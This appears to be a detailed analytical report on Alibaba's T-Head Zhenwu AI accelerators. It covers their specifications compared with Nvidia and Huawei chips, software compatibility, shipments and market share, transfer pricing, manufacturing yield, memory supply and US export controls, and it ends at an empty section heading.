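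In May, T-Head planned to release the V900 in the third quarter of 2027 and its successor, the J900, a year later, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. It has since moved the V900 up and now plans to mass-produce and sell it in the first quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) still gave that date on 26 November. T-Head wants to release a new generation every year, but the M890 came two years after the 810E, which Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* dates to the second quarter of 2024.

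### Supernodes and clusters

A supernode links many accelerators so closely that they work as one large machine. Alibaba Cloud's first supernode with the M890, the Panjiu AL128, contains 128 accelerators, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026). Together they have about 18,400 GB of memory, enough to hold nine copies of the weights in the two-trillion-parameter example.

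Yicai Global's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reported that the ICN Switch 1.0 connects 64 chips at full bandwidth. The AL128 has twice that many chips, so traffic between its two halves could be slower.

Wu said that M890 supernodes are already in large-scale commercial use and run models with more than two trillion parameters. T-Head says more than 1,000 V900 chips will work as a single system and share one pool of memory addresses, so one chip can read another's data without first packaging it as a network message.

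T-Head also says that a cluster can contain up to 500,000 V900s. A cluster consists of many supernodes that communicate over the data center's slower network, so developers have to divide up the work to keep most of the traffic inside each supernode. The figure of 500,000 is the most that the network design allows, and reported deployments are far smaller. Alibaba Cloud has run the 810E in clusters of 10,000 cards, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026), and the China Unicom project that BestHub described covers 16,384 T-Head cards in total.

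### How do the chips compare with Nvidia's and Huawei's?

The 810E is usually described as matching Nvidia's H20. Chen reported that it performs better than the A800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, and about as well as the H20. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026) placed it between the A800 and the H20.

Caixin's version fits the published specifications better. The 810E has as much memory as the H20, but the H20 uses faster HBM3 and has links of 900 GB/s, compared with 700 GB/s for the 810E. The A800 has 80 GB of memory and links of 400 GB/s, according to EEFocus (2025). These comparisons are based on the CCTV broadcast, and the specifications the media took from it don't include arithmetic speed.

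The 810E could even be slower at arithmetic than the A800, which is an A100 with slower links and the same normal 16-bit speed of 312 TFLOPS. BestHub's numbers suggest 119 TFLOPS for the 810E, if they refer to a 16-bit format. That would still fit the comparison to the H20, because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed far below the A100's. The 810E would then be reasonable for running models, where memory often limits speed, but weaker for training them.

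The M890 and V900 have to compete with stronger chips. The table gives normal 16-bit speeds, without sparsity, except for the M890.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | About 2,250 | 180–192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 425 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
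| T-Head M890 | 600, or 300 if that figure assumes sparsity | 144 GB | None known |

The M890 has slightly more memory than Nvidia's H200 but at most about 60% of its arithmetic speed. It is well behind the B200 in both memory and speed. If the V900 is three times as fast as the M890 in 16-bit formats, it would reach between 900 and 1,800 TFLOPS. The low end of that range is a little below the H200, and even the high end is below the B200. The V900 would have more memory than either Nvidia chip.

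Huawei is T-Head's most important Chinese competitor in this comparison. Its Ascend 910C combines two chips in one package, each with 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to *StrataCL* (2026). The 910C supports 16-bit formats and 8-bit whole numbers but not FP8, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The newer 950DT is slower in 16-bit formats but adds FP8 and FP4. Huawei advertises 6.43 petaflops in FP8 and 12.48 in FP4 for a server with eight 950DTs, or about 800 and 1,560 TFLOPS per chip.

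The V900 would beat both of these Ascend chips at 16-bit precision even on the lower estimate, so the claim that it is China's most powerful is plausible. The claim can't be checked for FP8 or FP4, which matter more for cheap inference. Huawei also presented new chip technology a week before the V900 appeared, so the V900 may face newer rivals by the time it goes on sale.

The supernodes Huawei has described in detail are larger than T-Head's. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, three times as many accelerators as the AL128. Together, its 910Cs would reach about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with at most 77 for the AL128. Huawei also offers a system with up to 1,024 Ascend 950 chips, about the size T-Head promises for the V900.

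All of these figures are theoretical maximums, taken from manufacturers or from papers that collect manufacturers' figures. Real speed depends on how well the software keeps the chip busy. Independent tests would answer many of these questions. Ideally, they would run the same model on each chip and measure its speed, cost and errors.

### Can customers use their existing software?

Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its accelerators. A customer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite code, replace missing functions and track down new errors. This work can cost more than the customer saves by buying cheaper chips.

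Switching from Nvidia to another company's chips can be difficult, as some Huawei users have found. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two projects that moved from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, one for evaluating the values that models express and another for testing models on medical images. The move took much more than translating the same code for a new chip. The researchers traced many failures to Huawei's chip and software rather than to their own models. There is no known study of this kind for Zhenwu.

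T-Head tries to reduce the problem by imitating CUDA. Its software accepts most of the commands that programs use to control Nvidia's chips, and most of those in NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between accelerators. Its compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip, accepts programs written in CUDA's version of C++. T-Head also offers close equivalents of Nvidia's tools for monitoring and debugging.

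Customers who use popular frameworks may have little code to change. Alibaba Cloud provides adapted versions of Megatron and DeepSpeed, which developers use for training, and of vLLM and SGLang, which they use to run finished models. Customers whose code is closely tuned to Nvidia's hardware will have more work. T-Head supports some of Nvidia's low-level instructions only partly, and programs that depend on a missing one will need changes.

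Alibaba Cloud's release notes also list faults, some of them serious. Its *SDK release note* for version 1.4 warned in three updates in a row that certain matrix multiplications could give wrong results in rare cases. In version 1.5, communication between servers could freeze at random when a job exceeded 16,000 tokens. Engineers had not found the cause when they first reported the problem, but the next update listed a fix for random freezes. Software for Nvidia's chips has faults too, and a public list of them is better than none. But customers who need reliable results would have to test their own models carefully before switching.

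Alibaba has kept developing T-Head's software. Alibaba Cloud's 2026 package for running models, *inference-xpu-pytorch 26.01*, uses version 2.0 of the software and supports five versions of vLLM. It also fixes a fault that made the model GLM-5 produce garbled answers. In July 2026, T-Head made its software stack, SAIL, open source, according to Yicai Global's *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (2026). Outside programmers can now investigate faults themselves and adapt the software. T-Head still needs to attract enough of these programmers, whose interest is one of Nvidia's main advantages.

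### Does Alibaba train its Qwen models on Zhenwu chips?

Training is a harder test of a chip than inference, because thousands of accelerators may have to work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the whole job. If Alibaba trained its best Qwen models on Zhenwu chips, that would be strong evidence of the chips' quality.

Alibaba told Yicai in January that it had used the 810E to both train and run Qwen, Chen reported. Cheng cited an earlier report by The Information, a US technology publication, that Alibaba had trained small and midsized models on the chip. The release notes offer indirect evidence that the chips are used for training. They describe a tool that finds the best arrangement of 810E cards for a Megatron training job, and a fix for jobs that froze while saving a model's weights.

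The evidence for the largest models is weaker. Wu named Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 as models that M890 supernodes support, but Kimi K3 is made by another company, Moonshot AI, so "support" probably means running finished models rather than training them. Alibaba has not said which Qwen models it trained on Zhenwu chips or what share of the training ran on them. "Training" can mean building a model from scratch, which takes the most computing power, or adjusting a finished one, which takes far less.

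A rough calculation suggests why Alibaba might have started with smaller models. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days takes about 18,500 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Meta reported using more than 16,000. If the 810E runs at 119 TFLOPS and uses its capacity as well as the H100 does, a cluster of 10,000 would need about two and a half years to do the same training. Finishing in 60 days would take roughly 30,000 M890s if each runs at 600 TFLOPS, or 61,000 at 300. Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic for their size, so Alibaba could train a large Qwen model with fewer chips than these figures imply.

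## Who uses T-Head's chips, and how large is the business?

Companies outside Alibaba mostly rent T-Head's accelerators from Alibaba Cloud, so T-Head's main buyer is probably its own parent. Alibaba says T-Head had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu accelerators by April 2026 and that more than 650 outside customers were using them by August. The market research firm IDC put T-Head's share of China's accelerator shipments at 7% in the first half of the year. T-Head's revenue is much less certain. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, reportedly said in March that it was around 10 billion yuan a year, but the chips have no known public price, so the figure can't be checked against shipments.

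### Shipments and customers

Alibaba gave its first shipment total on 19 March 2026, during the call on its quarterly results. T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February, according to a transcript on the brokerage site Futu by 業績會第一現場, *阿里巴巴2026財年Q3業績直播(即時傳譯)*. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 36% as AI Strategy Pays Off* (2026) reported the same total. Alibaba has since added these figures:

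| When Alibaba gave the figure | Chips | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 470,000 shipped by February | Over 400; over 60% of the chips served outsiders |
| May, with quarterly results | Over 100,000 in Alibaba Cloud's public cloud | Over 30 carmakers and self-driving companies; over 60% of T-Head's computing capacity served outsiders |
| May, with the M890 | Over 560,000 delivered | Over 400, in 20 industries |
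| 20 August | No new total | Over 650, in more than 20 industries |

No newer shipment total was known in early December. On 12 November, the Chinese newspaper Securities Daily (证券日报) still used the April shipment total and the August customer count in *阿里全资子公司平头哥拟赴港独立上市* (2026). The current total is certainly higher. According to Sina (新浪网), Wu said in August that Alibaba Cloud had begun large-scale sales of computing on M890 supernodes and that volumes would keep rising in the second half of the year.

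A summary on Alibaba's website attributed all 650 customers to the M890, but *June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), which Alibaba filed with the Hong Kong exchange, attributed them to the Zhenwu chips as a group, "including" the M890. The filed version is much more plausible because T-Head had unveiled the M890 only three months earlier.

The rise from 400 to 650 customers shows that more companies are willing to use the chips, but a handful of them could account for most of the use. A carmaker that rents thousands of accelerators and a startup that tries one for a week could each count as one customer.

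Zhang Yi, head of the Chinese consultancy iiMedia, told Securities Daily that the large shipments and wide use confirm that T-Head's chips are stable and practical. Shipments are weaker evidence for T-Head than they would be for an independent chip designer, because Alibaba may buy T-Head's chips for strategic reasons. Outside customers had a choice, although some may have taken Zhenwu chips because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's.

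### What does "over 60%" mean?

Alibaba has used this figure since March, but its meaning has changed. On the March call, Alibaba applied it to chips. In May, Alibaba Cloud applied it to computing capacity, which gives more weight to faster chips. Yicai Global quoted Wu as referring only to T-Head chips deployed within Alibaba Cloud.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with another of Alibaba's numbers. If 60% of the 560,000 delivered chips served outsiders, that would be 336,000 chips, but in May Alibaba said only that its public cloud, where customers share the company's data centers, had over 100,000. Some of the rest may be in private systems that Alibaba Cloud builds for a single customer, and some may run Alibaba's Qwen models for outsiders, who pay for the answers and don't choose the chip. Alibaba hasn't given a breakdown, and it may not have put every delivered chip to use.

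In each version, the figure describes who uses the chips, and the user is often not the buyer. When Alibaba Cloud buys an accelerator from T-Head and rents it to a carmaker, the chip serves an outside customer, but T-Head's sale is to Alibaba Cloud. T-Head could have 650 outside users and still depend on Alibaba for nearly all of its sales.

### T-Head's share of the Chinese market

IDC's estimates are the best independent check on Alibaba's numbers. IDC's reports aren't public, so the figures below come from press accounts of two that Reuters saw. The 2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. The 2026 figures are from TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), except the market total, which is from *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片*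 (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head | 265,000 (7%) | about 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | about 100,000 (5%) |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | about 80,000 (4%) |
| Whole market | about 4 million | 2.008 million |

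T-Head was second among Chinese suppliers in both periods, but Huawei shipped three to four times as many accelerators. T-Head's share barely changed while Nvidia lost 21 percentage points. Huawei, Cambricon and Kunlunxin all gained share, so T-Head seems to have picked up little of what Nvidia lost. Its half-year shipments were only about 6% above half of its 2025 total. Growth from the first half of 2025 could be much higher if T-Head, like Huawei, shipped most of that year's chips late in the year.

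These shares are based on units, so a slow accelerator counts as much as a fast one. IDC didn't say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include its advanced B200 and B300 chips, according to iFeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If they do, Nvidia's share of China's new computing power could be well above its share of units, and T-Head's could be well below 7%.

The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. This implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's count for that year was higher, at 1.65 million, because it included Chinese accelerators of all kinds. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market, far ahead of T-Head and others.

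IDC's numbers don't fit easily with Alibaba's either. Alibaba's two totals imply that T-Head shipped about 90,000 chips between February and April, nearly two thirds of what IDC counted for the whole half-year. T-Head may have delivered a large batch in the spring, or IDC may have missed some chips that went straight into Alibaba's data centers. IDC and Alibaba may also differ on when a chip counts as shipped.

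### Why sales to Alibaba are invisible today

Alibaba's consolidated accounts treat the parent and its subsidiaries as one company, so they exclude T-Head's sales to Alibaba Cloud. They include the revenue Alibaba Cloud earns from renting the chips to outside customers. T-Head's own accounts would show all its sales, including those to Alibaba.

These sales became even harder to see in 2026. In the June quarter, Alibaba merged T-Head and its cloud business into one reporting segment, AI Cloud and Compute Services, which had revenue of 48.4 billion yuan. Alibaba also reported an 18.3 billion yuan deduction for sales between its segments. T-Head's chip sales to Alibaba Cloud now take place within one segment, so they shouldn't appear in that deduction either.

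T-Head appears to have sold almost nothing outside Alibaba's cloud business in the June quarter of 2025. Alibaba originally reported revenue of 33,398 million yuan for the cloud business that quarter. After merging T-Head and the cloud business into one segment, it restated the figure as 33,418 million yuan, only 20 million more. That difference could understate T-Head's outside sales if Alibaba also moved something else between segments or deducted large sales by Alibaba Cloud to T-Head. The quarter was also more than a year ago, and T-Head may have found other buyers since.

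Alibaba Cloud also sells equipment. The segment's revenue from external customers grew 64% in the September quarter of 2026, or 67% excluding "compute equipment solutions", according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. It isn't known whether this equipment contains T-Head's chips. If it does, customers outside Alibaba own some of the chips, but T-Head's direct customer could still be Alibaba Cloud.

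### The price Alibaba pays

A transfer price is what one part of a group charges another. Changing it shifts profit between T-Head and Alibaba Cloud but doesn't change what the group earns. In a made-up example that leaves out electricity and other costs, a chip costs T-Head 25,000 yuan to produce and brings Alibaba Cloud 60,000 yuan in rent over its life. The group earns 35,000 yuan whatever T-Head charges Alibaba Cloud for the chip.

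| Transfer price | T-Head's profit | Alibaba Cloud's profit | Group's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan | 35,000 yuan |
| 40,000 yuan | 15,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan | 35,000 yuan |

Raising the price by a third triples T-Head's profit, even though the chip and the carmaker's rent stay the same. The price hardly matters to Alibaba's shareholders while Alibaba owns all of T-Head. After a listing, a low price would hurt T-Head's outside shareholders, while a high one would make T-Head look more profitable than it would be with independent customers.

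Alibaba Cloud announced that it would raise rental prices for computing on the 810E by 5% to 34% from 18 April, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba's T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline*. T-Head benefits only if it also raises the prices it charges Alibaba Cloud.

T-Head's sales also depend on how much its parent spends. Yicai reported that Alibaba's capital expenditure fell from 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter to 50.5 billion in the September quarter. Alibaba attributes such swings partly to the timing of its purchases. If it delayed an order for accelerators by one quarter, T-Head's quarterly revenue could drop sharply even if outside demand stayed strong.

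Alibaba may also come to depend more on T-Head. On 19 November, Wu said that Alibaba would use a rising share of domestic computing power as it made more of its own chips, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). T-Head would probably sell more chips, but still mostly to Alibaba.

### How much revenue could T-Head have?

The figure cited for annual revenue from T-Head's chips is 10 billion yuan. Huxiu traced it to Wu, who said in March that annualized revenue had reached the "ten-billion-yuan level" (百亿元级), which gives only a rough size. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, made the firmer claim that revenue exceeded 10 billion yuan. "Annualized" means that Alibaba scaled up a shorter period to a full year, and it isn't known which period it used or whether the figure includes sales to Alibaba Cloud. Still, the figure comes from a named source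 with access to the accounts. T-Head has published no financial data, so more precise figures without such a source are unreliable.

Another approach is to multiply shipments by price. Without a known price for a Zhenwu chip, the calculation needs an assumed one.

The table below uses round prices of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 yuan to show how much the result depends on the price. These are not estimates of what T-Head charges.

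The table's shipment figures are IDC's count for 2025 and two annual rates based on Alibaba's totals. Shipping 90,000 chips between February and April is an annual rate of 360,000 if it took three months, or 540,000 if it took two.

| Assumed price per chip | 265,000 chips | 360,000 chips | 540,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 yuan | 2.7 billion yuan | 3.6 billion | 5.4 billion |
| 30,000 yuan | 8.0 billion yuan | 10.8 billion | 16.2 billion |
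| 60,000 yuan | 15.9 billion yuan | 21.6 billion | 32.4 billion |

The highest result is 12 times the lowest, mostly because of the difference in price. The 540,000 column assumes that T-Head kept up its fastest known pace all year, but IDC's half-year count contradicts that.

To reach Wu's figure of 10 billion yuan, T-Head would need to sell 265,000 chips at an average price of about 38,000 yuan, or 540,000 at about 19,000. Shipment numbers cannot confirm or rule out his figure until T-Head's prices are known. The calculation covers only accelerators, so sales of T-Head's processors, network cards and storage controllers would add to the total. Chips sold to Alibaba Cloud count at the transfer price, which may differ from what an independent customer would pay.

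### What should the prospectus reveal?

T-Head's prospectus should replace most of these estimates with audited figures, normally for at least three financial years. The most useful would be:

- Revenue by product, ideally with the number of chips sold. Dividing one by the other would give the average price, the biggest unknown in the table above.
- Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. An unusually high or low margin could reflect the transfer price, especially if T-Head earns a different margin on sales to outsiders.
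- Research and development spending. T-Head has to pay for the design of each generation before it can sell a single chip, so it could have large sales and still lose money.
- The share of sales to Alibaba and to the other largest customers. Hong Kong prospectuses normally give the percentages for the largest customer and for the top five together.
- The supply agreement with Alibaba, including how the two set prices, how long the agreement lasts and whether Alibaba must buy a minimum amount. It should also show who gets the chips first when there aren't enough, and any annual limit on sales to Alibaba.

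## Who manufactures the chips, and how do export rules affect supply?

T-Head has not disclosed which companies make the silicon for its Zhenwu accelerators, supply their memory or assemble them. According to one press report, the first model uses a Chinese 7-nanometer process, which suggests that SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes it. American export rules keep T-Head from using better foundries abroad and restrict the equipment and memory available to chipmakers in China. The rules have also weakened Nvidia, but T-Head's share of the Chinese market has barely changed. Supply probably limits T-Head's sales more than demand or funding does.

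### From design to finished accelerator

The foundry prints T-Head's circuits in many layers on a silicon wafer, a disc 30 cm across. The wafer is then cut into pieces called dies. In a step called advanced packaging, a packaging company mounts the working dies beside stacks of HBM, on a base with wiring much finer than a circuit board's, and seals them together.

Foundries name their processes after lengths, such as 7 nanometers (nm), but the lengths are now only labels for generations of manufacturing technology. A lower number usually means more transistors in the same area.

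| Step | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | T-Head | T-Head | T-Head |
| Process | Chinese 7 nm, according to a press report | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Foundry | Undisclosed, probably SMIC | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM2e, supplier undisclosed | 144 GB HBM3, supplier undisclosed | 216 GB, type and supplier undisclosed |
| Packaging | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

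TrendForce relayed a report that T-Head's 810E accelerator had a cost advantage because it used domestic 7 nm technology, but the report didn't name the foundry. SMIC is the obvious candidate because China has only one production line that can make AI chips in volume, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡* (2026). But Huxiu also cited SMIC as saying that it makes only supporting chips, such as those that manage power, and not the main AI processors. SMIC has been under American trade restrictions since 2020, so it has good reason not to publicize such work.

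SMIC clearly has the technology to make 7 nm chips. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process, which it uses for a Huawei phone processor, packs transistors as densely as N6, an improved 7 nm process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

A chip designed in China can still contain foreign parts. Specialists who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck. Huawei had reportedly obtained the dies through a shell company. A teardown of a Zhenwu chip could identify its suppliers without T-Head's help, but there is no known teardown.

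T-Head has revealed even less about its newest model, the V900. The Taiwanese magazine 理財周刊 (Money Weekly) noted in *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026) that Alibaba had not disclosed the chip's manufacturing process, foundry or power consumption.

### Why manufacturing yield limits output

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a badly aligned layer can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain such a defect. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area.

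Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies mainly to improve yield, because it expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of the larger dies would work, against 45% of the smaller ones. After allowing for waste at the edges, a wafer has room for roughly 80 large dies or 143 small ones, so it would produce about 21 working large dies or 64 working small ones. Designers can also rescue some damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts.

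Yield is a particular problem for Chinese foundries. The most advanced foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get similar detail. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce another error.

In an August forecast, the American bank Goldman Sachs assumed that SMIC's yield on advanced processes would be 23% in 2026, rising to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, according to Huxiu. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. TSMC's yield on its 7 nm process is above 90%.

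The next table applies these yields to T-Head, assuming one 665-square-millimeter die per accelerator because T-Head hasn't published its die size. The assumed output is 540,000 accelerators a year, the fastest pace implied by Alibaba's shipment totals.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 18.4 | about 2,450 |
| 50% | 40 | about 1,130 |
| 75% | 60 | 750 |
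| 90% | 72 | about 630 |

At a yield of 23%, T-Head would need almost four times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips as it would at 90%. With a fixed allocation of wafers, it would make only about a quarter as many working chips, regardless of demand.

### How scarce is advanced capacity in China?

Analysts disagree widely about China's supply of advanced wafers. Goldman estimated that it fell 92% short of demand in 2025, Huxiu reported. Goldman expects the shortfall to narrow to 34% by 2035, when China would have capacity for 410,000 wafers a month and need 619,000. Its growth rates imply that supply in 2025 was only about 9,000 wafers a month.

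In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below much higher, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these estimates conservative. The Goldman and SemiAnalysis figures would nearly agree if Goldman counted only working output, since 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000.

The difference matters for T-Head because the 2,450 wafers a month in the example would be about 4% of SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate for 2026, but more than a quarter of Goldman's implied supply for 2025 if Goldman counted every wafer. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, while China's whole market was about 4 million accelerators in 2025. On that view, wafers are less of a problem than memory.

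Even if SMIC has enough total capacity, T-Head still has to get a share of it. Huawei needs the same processes for its phones and accelerators. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has said that the company fills existing customer commitments first and that a newcomer can't get ahead of them by offering more. Huxiu wrote that orders were booked until the end of the year and that latecomers' trial production runs were repeatedly delayed. It isn't known whether T-Head has a long-term contract. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is building its own factories, which could free some of SMIC's capacity for others.

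### Memory and packaging

A working processor die can't become a finished accelerator without its memory. If each accelerator uses one die, the number T-Head can make is roughly the smallest of these:

- working dies
- available HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator
- the number of accelerators its packaging companies can assemble

Extra dies don't increase output when memory is the smallest of the three. T-Head's newer models also need more memory per chip. If T-Head could buy 43.2 million GB of suitable memory in a year, it would have enough for 450,000 810Es, 300,000 M890s or 200,000 V900s. If the V900 really is three times as fast as the M890, making V900s instead of M890s would mean a third fewer chips but twice the total computing power.

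South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. American rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024. T-Head unveiled the M890, which uses HBM3, about 17 months after the restrictions began. The memory could come from stocks bought before then, from a Chinese manufacturer or through intermediaries, but T-Head hasn't said which.

The source matters because a stockpile eventually runs out, whereas a Chinese manufacturer could increase production. The most likely Chinese supplier is CXMT, which specializes in the type of memory used to make HBM. In June, the US government put CXMT back on its list of Chinese military companies, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026). That list mainly concerns business with the US military and doesn't stop CXMT from supplying T-Head.

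Packaging may be easier to expand. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reported that smaller Chinese packaging companies and startups were joining the largest ones in advanced packaging, increasingly for AI. (OSAT stands for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" and refers to a packaging company.) Packaging lets designers combine several smaller dies, which partly makes up for the lack of newer foundry processes but can't replace missing HBM.

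Alibaba said higher prices for chip components were one reason its capital expenditure rose in the September quarter, Yicai reported.

### Which American rules apply at each step?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls. They can cover products made outside the United States with American technology, so they also apply to companies such as TSMC and SK Hynix. The table shows the main rules in force in early December 2026.

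| Step | Rule | Consequence for T-Head or Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Licenses for advanced equipment, with wider controls since December 2024 | Chinese foundries have fewer and older machines |
| Foundries and packaging abroad | Presumption of January 2025, tightened on 19 November 2026 | T-Head can hardly use them for advanced chips |
| HBM | Licenses since December 2024 | Foreign memory is hard to buy legally |
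| Finished Nvidia chips | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips since January 2026 | Alibaba may be able to buy some, but not Nvidia's best |
| Computing power rented abroad | Licenses for large amounts since 19 November 2026 | Alibaba may lose access to advanced chips in other companies' data centers |

In December 2024, BIS added or revised controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment and extended them to more products made abroad, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the rule, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These restrictions affect T-Head indirectly, through its suppliers.

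The foundry rule affects T-Head more directly. BIS introduced it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data center accelerator. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists the three original ways to overcome that presumption:

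- The designer is on BIS's approved list or otherwise authorized, and attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and certain other countries, and verifies its transistor count.
- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

Since 19 November, only the first has been open to a designer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (전자신문) wrote in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through front companies in Southeast Asia. T-Head couldn't avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. In June, two US senators had asked for tighter limits on such orders, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip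 loophole* (2026).

The change probably makes little difference to the Zhenwu accelerators, because the two closed routes were for chips below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion, and even Nvidia's older A100 has 54 billion. The M890 also appears too powerful to export to China without a license. BIS calculates "total processing performance" (TPP) by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. At 600 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format, the M890 has a TPP of 9,600, twice the main limit of 4,800. If its normal speed is only 300 TFLOPS, its TPP is exactly at the limit.

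T-Head's other products may be affected more. T-Head could have used the closed routes for smaller chips, such as network cards and storage controllers. Its server processors are also at risk. Alibaba said in 2021 that the Yitian 710 used a 5 nm process, and only TSMC and Samsung mass-produced such chips then. T-Head hasn't said who will make the Yitian 720 and 730, due in 2027. To make them abroad with a similar process, it would need either a license or BIS's approval as a designer.

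Beijing does not appear to be the obstacle to using foreign chipmakers. It introduced rules in August to enforce originality in Chinese chip design, but still allows companies to have their chips made by TSMC and Samsung, according to *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (Shilov, 2026).

### Can Alibaba still buy Nvidia's chips?

The United States allows some sales under license. In January, BIS (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The newer B200 exceeds both limits.

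The conditions make these sales more expensive and limit their volume. The chips must be tested in a US laboratory and would presumably face a 25% tariff when they enter the country, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The total computing power sold under these licenses can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The buyer also has to explain how it checks its customers, and the application must name any intended remote users in China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* sets out these terms.

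Alibaba can't avoid the license by buying through a foreign subsidiary. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS confirmed that sellers need one to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips are going.

Beijing's position is less clear, because it has guided purchases mainly through private instructions to companies. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200 imports. These reports suggest Beijing wants companies to use domestic chips but will allow some imports while supply is short. No known public Chinese rule settles which Nvidia chips Alibaba could buy in December 2026.

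Nvidia was still China's largest supplier of accelerators in the first half of 2026. So neither the US nor China had completely closed the market by then, but this is weak evidence about the market after November.

### What was Eddie Wu warning about?

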